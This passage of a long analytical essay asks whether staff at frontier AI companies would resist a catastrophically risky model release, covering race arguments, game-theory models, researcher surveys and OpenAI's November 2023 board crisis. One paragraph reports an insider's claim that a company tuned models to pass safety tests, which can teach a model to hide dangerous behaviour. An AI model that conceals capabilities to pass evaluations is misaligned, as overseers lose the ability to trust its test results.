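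A commenter from an organisation that promotes self-governance by AI companies replied that investors had already accepted visible limits on profit. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, and Anthropic's legal form allowed it to pursue public benefit. The commenter added that a company in a strong position can make some sacrifices, and that a serious accident might drive away investors and staff before anyone built the most powerful AI. OpenAI's cap is a poor example now, since the company dropped it in its 2025 restructuring.

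*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) gives the commenter better support. Fried and Reiter find that OpenAI and Anthropic each raise billions of dollars from investors who want profits, while letting self-appointed insiders decide how much profit to give up for humanity's benefit. So investors will fund a company whose leaders have the power to sacrifice profit. They may object once the leaders use that power, and Fried and Reiter call the conflict deep and potentially unmanageable. The profit-maximiser argument would fail if a company gave up a large share of its revenue for safety, year after year, and still raised money as easily as its rivals.

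### Safety work that costs little

Thane Ruthenis, who also writes on LessWrong, thinks that an AI company pursues power and more capable AI above everything else. In this model, safety research, internal policies and the staff's view of themselves as responsible people influence the company only while they barely slow it down. When one of them seriously obstructs the company's progress, the company changes or discards it. Employees then find a reason to see this as the responsible choice, or they leave. Ruthenis believes that many of them, possibly including the leaders, are sincere throughout.

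A large safety team is not evidence against this model, because it can be expensive and still use only a small part of the budget. Ruthenis cites OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people and did not get the computing power the company had promised it.

One commenter who defended safety jobs at AI companies conceded that teams building more capable models hate it when a safety review delays their release. But the commenter wrote that these teams mind much less if safety researchers take 5% of the company's computing power, which is a huge amount for research, so safety staff can do a lot of good by asking for things the company can easily spare. Another commenter replied that the company would be giving these things up for good publicity. The two disagreed about the value of the research, but neither expected a company to welcome delay, and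 employees who wanted to stop a catastrophic gamble would have to delay a release.

Ruthenis asked readers for a case from the previous four years in which an AI company had made a real sacrifice for safety that wouldn't predictably help its reputation or products. Ruthenis could think of only one, Anthropic's ongoing dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Ruthenis expected that Anthropic would give in, openly or gradually, or that the government would destroy the company, but promised to think better of Anthropic if it lost the partnership at great harm to itself and stayed at the frontier.

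Fortune (2026) reported that by May 2026 Google, OpenAI and several other companies had signed deals with the Pentagon and only Anthropic had refused. The Pentagon told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic challenged the decision in court, and in July Fortune still counted it among the world's leading AI companies. If losing the partnership cost Anthropic a great deal, this is the result Ruthenis had said in advance would be evidence against the model. Google's conduct fits the model better. Lovely recounts that more than 600 Google employees asked the chief executive to refuse classified work, but the company signed anyway. Those employees were, however, a small part of Google's workforce.

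A dispute over military contracts is also quite different from a decision about a model that might kill everyone. Anthropic made a more similar decision in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, from general release because of what the model could do. Anthropic gave up sales, although the announcement also advertised how powerful the model was. The decision would be stronger evidence against Ruthenis's view if a rival had already been selling an equally capable model.

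## The view that staff would agree, because losing to a rival looks worse

An employee who fears a catastrophe and is hard to replace may still help release a dangerous model because she expects a rival to release something worse. She thinks her company's lead makes everyone safer, so the company doesn't need to pay for her consent or overrule her, and she doesn't want her colleagues to refuse either. She might sign a pledge to stop work if it also covered rivals, but not if it covered only her own company.

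Her reasoning is the race argument that slowing down alone is pointless or harmful because a less careful rival would take the lead. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers Silicon Valley's AI community, has heard it from researchers at frontier AI companies, whom she interviewed off the record about why they build something that worries them. Sun described a common attitude as "If I don't do it, they're going to do it" in a conversation Qureshi recorded with her for 80,000 Hours on June 4, 2026.

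### When continuing looks right

According to the race argument, an AI company should continue whenever catastrophe is less likely if it leads than if a rival does. Suppose its staff put the risk at 10% if their company leads and 20% if a rival does. By their estimates, stopping would double the risk, so they continue.

The same comparison can justify giving up safeguards. Suppose that cutting a month of testing keeps the company ahead but raises *a* to 13%. That is still below the rival's 20%, so the staff accept it. Two more cuts of the same size bring *a* to 19%, and the company is now hardly safer than the rival.

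The condition also sets no limit on how much risk a company may take. A company with a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe would meet it if its rival had a 70% chance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that government officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

This simple version assumes that a company that continues will lead, and that continuing adds no danger. In practice, continuing only improves the company's odds of leading, and it also makes its rivals hurry. Let k be the increase in its chance of leading, and s the risk that the extra speed adds for everyone. Continuing then lowers the total risk only if k(b − a) is greater than s. If a is 10% and b is 20%, a company that raises its chance of leading by 30 percentage points lowers the risk by 3 points. If the extra speed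 adds more than 3 points, continuing raises the total risk.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field," but he believes that a leading company has had a larger effect by pulling others towards better practices (Amodei, 2026). For example, he says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take much more interest in it. If he is right, Anthropic lowers the risk even when a rival leads, and the formula leaves out this benefit.

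Others think that a and b are about the same. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from the website for a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, argues that no team using anything like modern methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. On that view, it makes no difference who leads, and continuing only brings the catastrophe closer.

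### Three companies that each trust themselves

Suppose staff at each of three companies put the risk at 10% if their own company leads and 20% if a rival does. All three companies continue, and each shortens its testing because the other two are close behind. This could raise the risk to 25% whoever leads, above the 20% that each group wanted to avoid. Yet a company that stopped alone might achieve little, because the other two would still be racing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares AI companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

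Only one company can be the most careful, so at least two of the three groups are mistaken. If an employee learns that staff at both rivals trust their own companies as much as she trusts hers, and she has no better evidence than they do, she should give her company a one-in-three chance of being the most careful. The risk if it leads is then ⅓ × 10% + ⅔ × 20%, or about 17%, and the same calculation gives about 17% for each rival. She no longer has a reason to prefer that her own company lead, and any danger from the added speed counts against continuing.

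All three groups may still be sincere. The selective hiring that *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* describes could fill each company with people who trust it more than its rivals. Employees also see their own company's precautions every day, but hear about a rival's mainly when something goes wrong.

### How rivals respond

The race argument usually treats rivals' behavior as fixed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equally careful companies that choose how much computing power to spend on making AI more capable. When they race, they go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximized their joint profits, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. Gan took the 18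 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, so the model illustrates how much competition could matter rather than forecasting the danger.

In the model, a racing company accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard, a running total of the monthly danger, by at least 0.083. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. Most of the difference comes from competition for a commercial prize. Arriving a month earlier raises a company's chance of winning at its rivals' expense, but if all three arrive a month later, their chances stay the same.

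Gan finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way, which supports the race argument. But the model also suggests that a company's departure would matter. With two companies racing instead of three, the same progress takes about 28 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 53%. An employee who thinks her company is unusually careful would have to weigh that care against the speed the company adds to the race.

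Rivals may also hold back without a rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that watch each other's progress and would both lose their profits in a disaster. If the danger is low, both race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader pauses to let safety research catch up. In between, both racing and restraint can be stable, and which one occurs depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do. In that case, staff who insist that a rival will never slow down could help cause the race they fear. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their most advanced models for a while, as AI companies can.

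Some experimental evidence suggests that people take risks because a rival does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants for a simplified race. In each round, a player chose between a safe step and an unsafe one, which went 1.5 times as far and paid more but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%. Players chose the unsafe step about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

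Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe step after their opponent had just chosen it, and players who were behind tended to choose it more than those who were ahead. The researchers found these patterns only in exploratory analysis, after the data failed to support their original hypotheses. The players also risked only their own payoffs, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether people would risk other people's lives.

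### A sound argument or an excuse

The race argument is sound if the company is more careful than its rivals and uses its lead to make its models safer. Suppose a company is six months ahead. It could take four of those months to test and fix its model and still release it two months before anyone else. If it uses all six to train a more powerful model, the lead hasn't improved safety. Employees can check this better than outsiders, because they know when a model was ready and what the company did before releasing it.

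Amodei says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Its decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the kind of evidence that would support this claim. In his earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. These evaluators could judge how careful the company is without having chosen to work there.

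Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, hopes he would have done what Joseph Rotblat did. Rotblat, a physicist, worked on the American atomic bomb because he feared Hitler would get one, and resigned once it was clear that Hitler would not. An employee can test whether she sincerely believes the race argument by asking herself in advance what would make her stop, such as a rival adopting the same safeguards or her own company dropping them. If nothing would, or if she finds a new rival to fear whenever the old one falls behind, she is using the race argument as an excuse.

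Another test is how she would feel if a rival won safely. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarizes a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which a number e measures the "enmity" between competitors. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Someone who cares only about avoiding catastrophe has an e of zero and would be content to lose to a safe rival. The closer her e is to 1, the more she is racing to win. She may have an unselfish reason for wanting to win, such as fear of what an authoritarian government would do with a perfectly controllable AI, but that is a different reason from safety.

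Some critics reject even the sound version. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin doubts that most people would forgive Anthropic for endangering them on the grounds that other companies were already doing so. He argues that many people think it is simply wrong to risk extinction. A defender can reply that if the company's estimates are right, those people would be in more danger if it withdrew. The disagreement is partly moral, so better estimates of a and b would not settle it.

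Some staff who once accepted the argument lose faith in it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Singularity Paradox* names Jacob Coxon of Anthropic as one of many worried employees who leave, and predicts that AI companies will speed up once they have gone.

### Other reasons to accept the risk

Sun found that hope was the more common answer among researchers. They expect AI to end disease, make people immortal and free them from work they dislike, and many will accept some danger to get there. Amodei has a personal reason to share this hope, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

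This hope is a weaker reason to hurry than it appears, and Amodei himself now wants to slow down. About 60 million people die each year, and with 8 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Even if AI would end all death immediately, a year's delay that lowered the risk by one point would save more people now living, in expectation, than would die during the delay. The hope is a reason to hurry only if delay does little for safety.

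Sun also encountered a widespread belief that the path of technology is already set and that somebody will build superintelligence whatever anyone does. Unlike the race argument, this belief doesn't depend on the employee's own company being safer than its rivals. It makes refusing seem useless without giving her any reason to think her work helps.

Other employees doubt that AI is seriously dangerous, so they would not need the race argument to agree. Leo Gao guesses that the vast majority of OpenAI's staff do not take extinction seriously, while Sun's impression is that researchers quite often put the chance of AI killing everyone at about 10%. These accounts seem to conflict, but both may be right, since Gao was describing a whole company and Sun talked mainly to researchers.

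A few people don't mind if humans lose control. One man told Sun at a conference that he worried more about "what if the monkeys are still running the show?", meaning humans. Another influential figure was more interested in what AIs would do with one another in a thousand years than in what would happen to people next year. Qureshi suggested such talk might be posturing, and Sun agreed that some of what she hears is exaggerated. She does not think the view is common inside the companies. It could still matter if senior people hold it, because they would not count a loss of human control as a catastrophe.

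These motives are often mixed with financial ones. The researcher in Sun's account who stays in the race to make it safer adds that he might as well "get my bag", meaning secure his own wealth before AI takes over most jobs. An outsider can't easily tell which reason keeps him there, and he may not know himself.

### What such staff would do

Staff who believe the race argument should call for rules that bind every company and keep working until those rules exist, and many do. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces public comments by staff who signed the July 2026 statement on slowing AI development. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Swante Scholz of Google worried that the company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Neither comment mentioned refusing to work.

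Joe Carlsmith has done much the same. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he announced that he would start at the company in November 2025 and help design the character of its model, Claude. By March 2026 he had published *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which he wrote in a personal capacity while still working there.

Company leaders make the same argument. Anthropic has argued that a meaningful pause would need several leading companies in several countries to agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Amodei's September plan had three steps, and Anthropic took on only one of them by itself, the use of outside evaluators. Limits on speed would have to wait for other companies and governments. When staff and executives agree on this, staff may not resist, however worried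 they are.

An employee can also easily sign a call for common rules for other reasons, such as fear of losing her job or a wish to protect her shares. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace. A limit on everyone's speed could help the leader stay ahead. The leader also has the least excuse for not slowing down a little on its own. The AI Daily Brief reports that critics of the July statement accused the industry of asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself. The charge is only half right for any single company, because it can stop its own work but not its rivals'.

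If a company dropped the safeguards that had made it the safer choice, employees who sincerely believe the race argument would behave differently from the rest, because they would have lost their reason to help it win. They would also accept a binding limit even if it reduced their company's revenue. The US government has not yet tested this by imposing one. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but Gan notes that it sets no limit on speed. The US Treasury answered calls for a pause by applying the race argument to countries: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

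## What AI researchers and company staff say they want

Whether employees would refuse a catastrophic gamble, give in to it or support it depends partly on how dangerous they think it is and what they would sacrifice to prevent it. A good poll could measure both, but nobody has published a representative survey of staff at any frontier AI company. Researchers have instead surveyed people who publish papers on AI, most of whom work at universities, and a small number of American AI professionals. Evidence about frontier companies' staff comes mainly from insiders' impressions and employees who chose to talk.

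### More safety research, but not slower progress

In a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, 68% of the 524 respondents said that AI safety should have a higher priority than it did (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). The response rate was 17%, and the sample included more academics than company researchers.

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, offering them $50 or an equal donation to charity. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. About 15% of those contacted, or 2,778 people, took part, and each saw only some of the questions. Of the 1,329 who answered a question about how much society should prioritize AI safety research, 70% said it should be prioritized more than it was at the time.

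That question defined safety research very broadly, as any AI research aimed mainly at reducing risks. The examples included work on long-term existential risk, making models easier to interpret, and policy work on spreading AI's benefits. Some respondents saw a version that also listed bias, but their answers did not differ significantly. A researcher who worries about unfair hiring software could therefore give the same answer as one who fears human extinction. If a company replaced its team on controlling superhuman AI with a larger one on bias, some of the 70% might well approve.

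The question also included no trade-off. A society can fund more safety research without delaying any models, just as a company can give its safety researchers 5% of its computing power and keep its launch dates. Grace and colleagues asked separately which speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. If the people who answered the two questions had similar views, at least half of those who wanted more safety research did not want slower progress.

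For the question about speed, respondents had to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, which ruled out the main objection to slowing down. Support for a delay by one company could be lower than 35%, because its employees would have to consider that a rival may not wait.

More than half of the respondents called the alignment problem very important or one of the most important problems in the field, and more than half thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on than those other problems.

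Low response rates add to the uncertainty. If 15% of a population answers a survey and 70% of them say yes, the true share could be anywhere from 10.5%, if everyone else would have said no, to 95.5%, if everyone else would have said yes. Neither extreme is plausible. Grace and colleagues kept their invitations vague to avoid attracting people with particular views, and their checks found no bias large enough to change the results much, although they could not check the opinions of people who never replied.

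The answers are also old. In 2023 the respondents thought AI was about 22 years from proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals. By September 2026, according to Fortune, OpenAI was briefing reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models. Shah recalled that researchers at Google DeepMind had grown more worried about safety because AI had become more capable, so a new survey might find more support for caution.

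AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, forum user AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer figures, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the results "should be out soon". The list of posts on the AI Impacts blog still didn't include them in January 2026.

### How many researchers expect a catastrophe

In the 2023 survey, 1,321 people estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16%, because a minority gave very high numbers. Across this and three similar questions, 38% to 51% of respondents put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more.

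That is the same risk as in VojtaKovarik's example, in which a release had a 10% chance of destroying the world. But the respondents were estimating the danger from all future AI, while an employee decides about one model at a time. If 50 releases shared a 10% risk equally, each would carry about 0.2%. So even someone with a high overall estimate might see no reason to refuse to work on the next release.

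Many respondents probably had no settled number in mind. Another 661 people estimated the chance of extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by humans' inability to control advanced AI. This is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it cannot be more likely than the disaster as a whole, yet the median estimate was higher, at 10%. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

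Who answers a survey may affect its results just as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two surveys that asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed, but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in a survey the following year. The difference in timing may explain part of the gap. A survey that a company's most worried employees pass around among themselves could exaggerate its staff's fears.

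In June and July 2024, a team at University College London surveyed AI researchers without asking them for probabilities. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking for the odds of extinction treats researchers as if they could foresee the future, and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. The team invited 99,516 people who had published AI-related papers to take the unpaid survey. About 7.6% began it, and the analysis used 4,260 responses. The first report on the survey, *Visions, values, voices*, appeared in March 2025.

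Only 9% of these researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. The survey also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. Deliberate malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. The total rises to at most 10% with worries about alignment and control, loss of human agency and unspecified dangers included, since O'Donovan and colleagues could count one answer in several categories.

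The UCL results are compatible with a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction. A researcher may give that estimate and still worry more about faked videos, because she can already see the harm they do. Both kinds of answer help predict whether staff would refuse. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may listen when a colleague shows her an alarming test result, but if she rarely thinks about the danger, she is less likely to look for such a result or to act when the evidence is ambiguous.

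About half of the UCL respondents thought AGI was inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed, but they were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Frontier AI companies are trying to build AGI, so they probably attract many people who expect it. If so, their research staff could be both more worried than the average AI researcher and more eager to keep developing AI.

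More than three quarters of the sample worked at universities or other research organisations, and the rest worked for companies of all kinds or in the public sector. Researchers at companies were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% to 4%). This suggests that company researchers may be somewhat less alarmed than academics, though most of the companies were probably not building frontier models.

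Newer surveys also don't focus on staff at frontier AI companies. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which 77% prioritized AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over the direct pursuit of AGI. Bao and colleagues grouped 2,352 AI scientists by their attitudes and found that the largest group, about 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and found that they, like the public, wanted more regulation. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, drew on 272 international experts to rank AI's risks, but a ranking doesn't show what those experts think a company should give up to reduce them.

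### What people say they would do

Zhang and colleagues asked what researchers would do if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Of those who answered, 31% said they would resign or threaten to.

Threatening to resign is much easier than resigning, however, and doing so in an anonymous survey carries no risk. Respondents can imagine taking a stand without thinking about their mortgages, their visas or the extra work they would leave their colleagues. Even so, if only a tenth of the 31% meant it, a team of 200 would include about six people prepared to act, who could embarrass their employer but probably not stop it.

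Survey answers can also understate resistance. A researcher who cannot imagine resigning alone might resign after 20 colleagues had left, but if a survey doesn't specify what her colleagues are doing, she has to guess.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed people more like the employees in question. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, used LinkedIn to find about 4,000 people with AI skills at companies in six American cities, and received 160 responses (4%) in the spring of 2020. Of the respondents, 38% felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Pentagon, nearly 40% felt neutral and less than a quarter felt negative. A later CSET comparison found that most technology professionals in a second survey were also willing to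 do such work.

People's answers depended heavily on what the work was for. Aiken and colleagues presented each respondent with one of five hypothetical Pentagon contracts that their employer was considering bidding for. Of the 21 people asked about predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 18 were willing to work on the project, compared with 8 of the 19 asked about giving American soldiers augmented-reality headsets for combat. These groups are small, but the difference between relief work and combat also appeared when the projects involved allied countries.

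In the combat versions, people most often mentioned avoiding the project themselves. A company can easily satisfy that preference and still go ahead with the project by giving the work to someone else.

The respondents also trusted their own employers, rating them and universities as the most trustworthy developers of AI in the public interest, ahead of the government and the military. This trust makes the race argument persuasive inside several companies at once. Respondents whose employers had held Pentagon contracts were also more positive about such work. They may have grown used to it, or people who disliked it may have left or never joined.

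In a different survey, 93% of respondents agreed that a company should pause development if it detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This seems to be the figure most favorable to the view that staff would refuse. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, covers 51 leading experts from AGI companies, universities and civil society, out of 92 invited. The full paper, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), lists those who agreed to be named, including Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind and academics at Oxford and Berkeley.

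Almost anyone could agree with that statement, because it doesn't say how dangerous "sufficiently" is. Two experts could agree that some possible model would justify a pause, yet disagree about every model a company has built so far. The experts also didn't have to say what they would do if the company carried on regardless. The result is good evidence that a small group of experts accepted the principle in 2023, but weak evidence about whether engineers would enforce it.

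### Evidence from inside the companies

Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2022 that most of the company's employees had not joined mainly to reduce existential risk from AI. He was giving his impression, not survey results. He thought more people had joined to reduce risks of some kind or to help make AI beneficial, and that some had come to care about existential risk after joining.

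His account weakens the argument that staff would refuse because of their reasons for taking the job, at least for the company as a whole. It is weaker evidence about staff today because OpenAI has since grown several times larger, though Leo Gao's more recent impression of the company is similar. A worried minority could still hold the jobs that matter most to a release.

The best-known interviews with staff come from *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), a report that the company Gladstone AI wrote for the US State Department, which did not endorse its views. Gladstone spoke to more than 200 people. According to *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024), these included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, some of whom shared their concerns on condition that neither they nor their company would be named.

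One employee thought their company was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down its work on more powerful systems. Another said their company expected AGI soon but had no adequate way to keep it under human control. Many technical staff privately thought security at their companies was too weak to stop a determined attacker from stealing the models. Someone with direct knowledge of one company's methods believed it was adjusting its models to pass safety tests, which can teach a model to hide dangerous behavior without removing it.

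These accounts describe particular failures that the speakers had seen at work, which makes them more useful than a general statement of concern. They also show that people who know about a problem do not always speak publicly about it. According to Jeremie Harris, a co-author of the report, many of the speakers feared that they would lose influence over later decisions if they blew the whistle.

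But these interviews cannot show how common such worries are. Harris described Gladstone as a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their companies would avoid a catastrophe, and people without such doubts had little reason to contact it. VentureBeat reported that the 200 also included company executives, cybersecurity experts and national security officials from several countries, so the worried employees could have been a few dozen people or fewer.

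Worried experts also don't necessarily work at frontier companies. Safety specialists interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) commonly named support for the leading AGI companies as one of their own movement's mistakes, because they thought it had led to a race. Anyone who believes that has a good reason to work somewhere else. A survey of the safety field would include these people, even though they are not in a position to refuse to release a company's model.

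More recent evidence has the same weakness. AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns, has published summaries of 16 anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026. All involved worries about safety or leadership at frontier companies, and the companies listed are Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The cases show that some insiders still object strongly enough to go outside the company, but not how many. More than 1,300 employees signed the July 2026 statement, by Fortune's count, but that doesn't show what the other employees think.

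AIWI has also invited staff at six companies to take an anonymous online survey about which concerns they could raise, what stops them and how their employers respond. Respondents may skip any question, including the one about where they work, and AIWI uses industry trivia questions to identify impostors. The answers could reveal a good deal about the obstacles to speaking up, but they would be a poor guide to opinion across a company because employees with a complaint are more likely to take the survey.

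### A question that names a price

A better survey would ask employees to choose between less danger and something else they want. Surveys have come close to this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reproduces a question from a survey by Field: "Which best describes your position on when we should build AGI?" The answers range from never to as fast as possible. Someone who answers "eventually, but not soon" accepts a delay, but hasn't said what they would give up for it or whether they would want it if only their own company waited.

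In 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, compared how likely people who work on national security thought an AI-caused catastrophe was with the risk they would tolerate to keep the United States ahead in AI. According to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% thought the likelihood was at or above the level they would tolerate. Mauro (2026) gives the size and make-up of the sample in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. Nobody has published the same comparison for the engineers who build the models.

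For company staff, the question could go like this:

> Suppose releasing your company's next model now has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills most people. Waiting six months would lower the chance to 2%, but your shares would lose $100,000 in value. Should the company wait?

The researchers would randomly vary the loss, the length of the delay and the reduction in risk across respondents. If c is the most an employee would give up to reduce the chance of catastrophe by r, she values avoiding the catastrophe at about c/r. Someone who would give up $100,000, but not $300,000, for a reduction of one percentage point values avoiding the catastrophe at between $10 million and $30 million. Her answer reflects her concern for other people as well as for herself and her family.

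The same loss would affect an employee with $200,000 in shares differently from one with $20 million, so the survey should also ask about wealth, in broad bands that protect anonymity. It should then ask each employee to estimate the danger from the company's next model. Otherwise, someone who would wait under the stated odds but thinks the real odds are one in a million would seem likely to object, even though she would probably help release the model.

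Some respondents should read that rivals would also wait, and others that rivals would not. If 80% of the first group supported the delay but only 35% of the second did, the gap of 45 percentage points would directly measure how many people the race argument persuades. If support were equally low in both groups, the reason would more likely be money, enthusiasm for the technology or doubt about the benefits of waiting.

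Supporting a delay is still easier than refusing to work, so the survey would need a second part on whether employees would carry on, ask for another assignment, refuse or resign if the company decided to go ahead. They could answer once assuming they would be alone, and again assuming that 20 of their 100 closest colleagues had already refused. They could also guess how many colleagues would support the delay. Grace and colleagues asked researchers a similar question about the arrival of human-level AI, and 44% thought they disagreed little with the typical researcher. If staff badly underestimated how many colleagues shared their view, a pledge that takes effect only after enough people sign would be more likely to work.

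An independent organisation would have to choose respondents at random from a list of all employees. Only the company can supply that list, and its managers might not want to learn, or let investors learn, that most of their research staff would delay the next model. With 400 answers, the organisation could estimate the share of employees who want a delay to within about five percentage points, if those who declined to answer had similar views. The team that trains the largest models is so small that the organisation should try to survey all of it, and report its answers separately only if nobody could identify individuals from them.

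Even in this survey, the losses would be hypothetical. An employee who says she would give up $100,000 knows that nobody will take it from her, and some employees would change their minds if the money were real. But questions that name a specific loss make an easy answer harder to give, and they would at least distinguish people who want more safety research from people who would accept a later release to get a safer model.

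## Money against caution: OpenAI's staff in November 2023

Unlike employees answering a survey about hypothetical losses, OpenAI's staff had real money at stake in November 2023. They were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board's duty was to put the company's public mission ahead of profit. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave unless Altman came back, and he returned five days after his dismissal.

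People who expect staff to choose money over caution cite this case more than any other. It supports their view only if the staff believed safety was at stake.

### From the firing to Altman's return

A nonprofit with a six-member board controlled OpenAI at the time. Three members worked at the company: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner, a researcher at CSET, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

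On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. They made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive and took Brockman off the board. He resigned within hours, and several other important employees followed, as Oreskovic recounts in *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (2023).

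By Saturday, Altman and Brockman were pitching a new company to investors. OpenAI's own investors were planning to threaten lawsuits and to ask Microsoft, the company's largest backer, to withhold computing power. The board reportedly agreed in principle to resign, but then hesitated and missed a deadline for averting a mass resignation by staff. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI, but the talks soon ended. Sutskever later testified that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were more supportive.

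Altman returned to the office on Sunday to negotiate, with the support of Murati and other executives. The board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as the new interim chief executive. Microsoft promised to hire Altman, Brockman and any employee who wanted to join them.

The staff letter appeared on Monday, and Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reprinted it in full. The signers told the directors that they were not competent to oversee OpenAI. They said they might move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and Brockman, appointed two new independent directors and then resigned in full. Nearly 500 people had signed when Neowin published the letter. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati signed, and so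 did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

The directors were still willing that evening to test the staff's threat to quit. Late on Tuesday they gave way. Altman returned, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became its chair. His colleagues were D'Angelo and the economist Larry Summers (Taylor, 2023). The staff did not get everything they had asked for, because D'Angelo, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, kept his seat, and neither Altman nor Brockman immediately regained his.

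### What the directors knew and what staff heard

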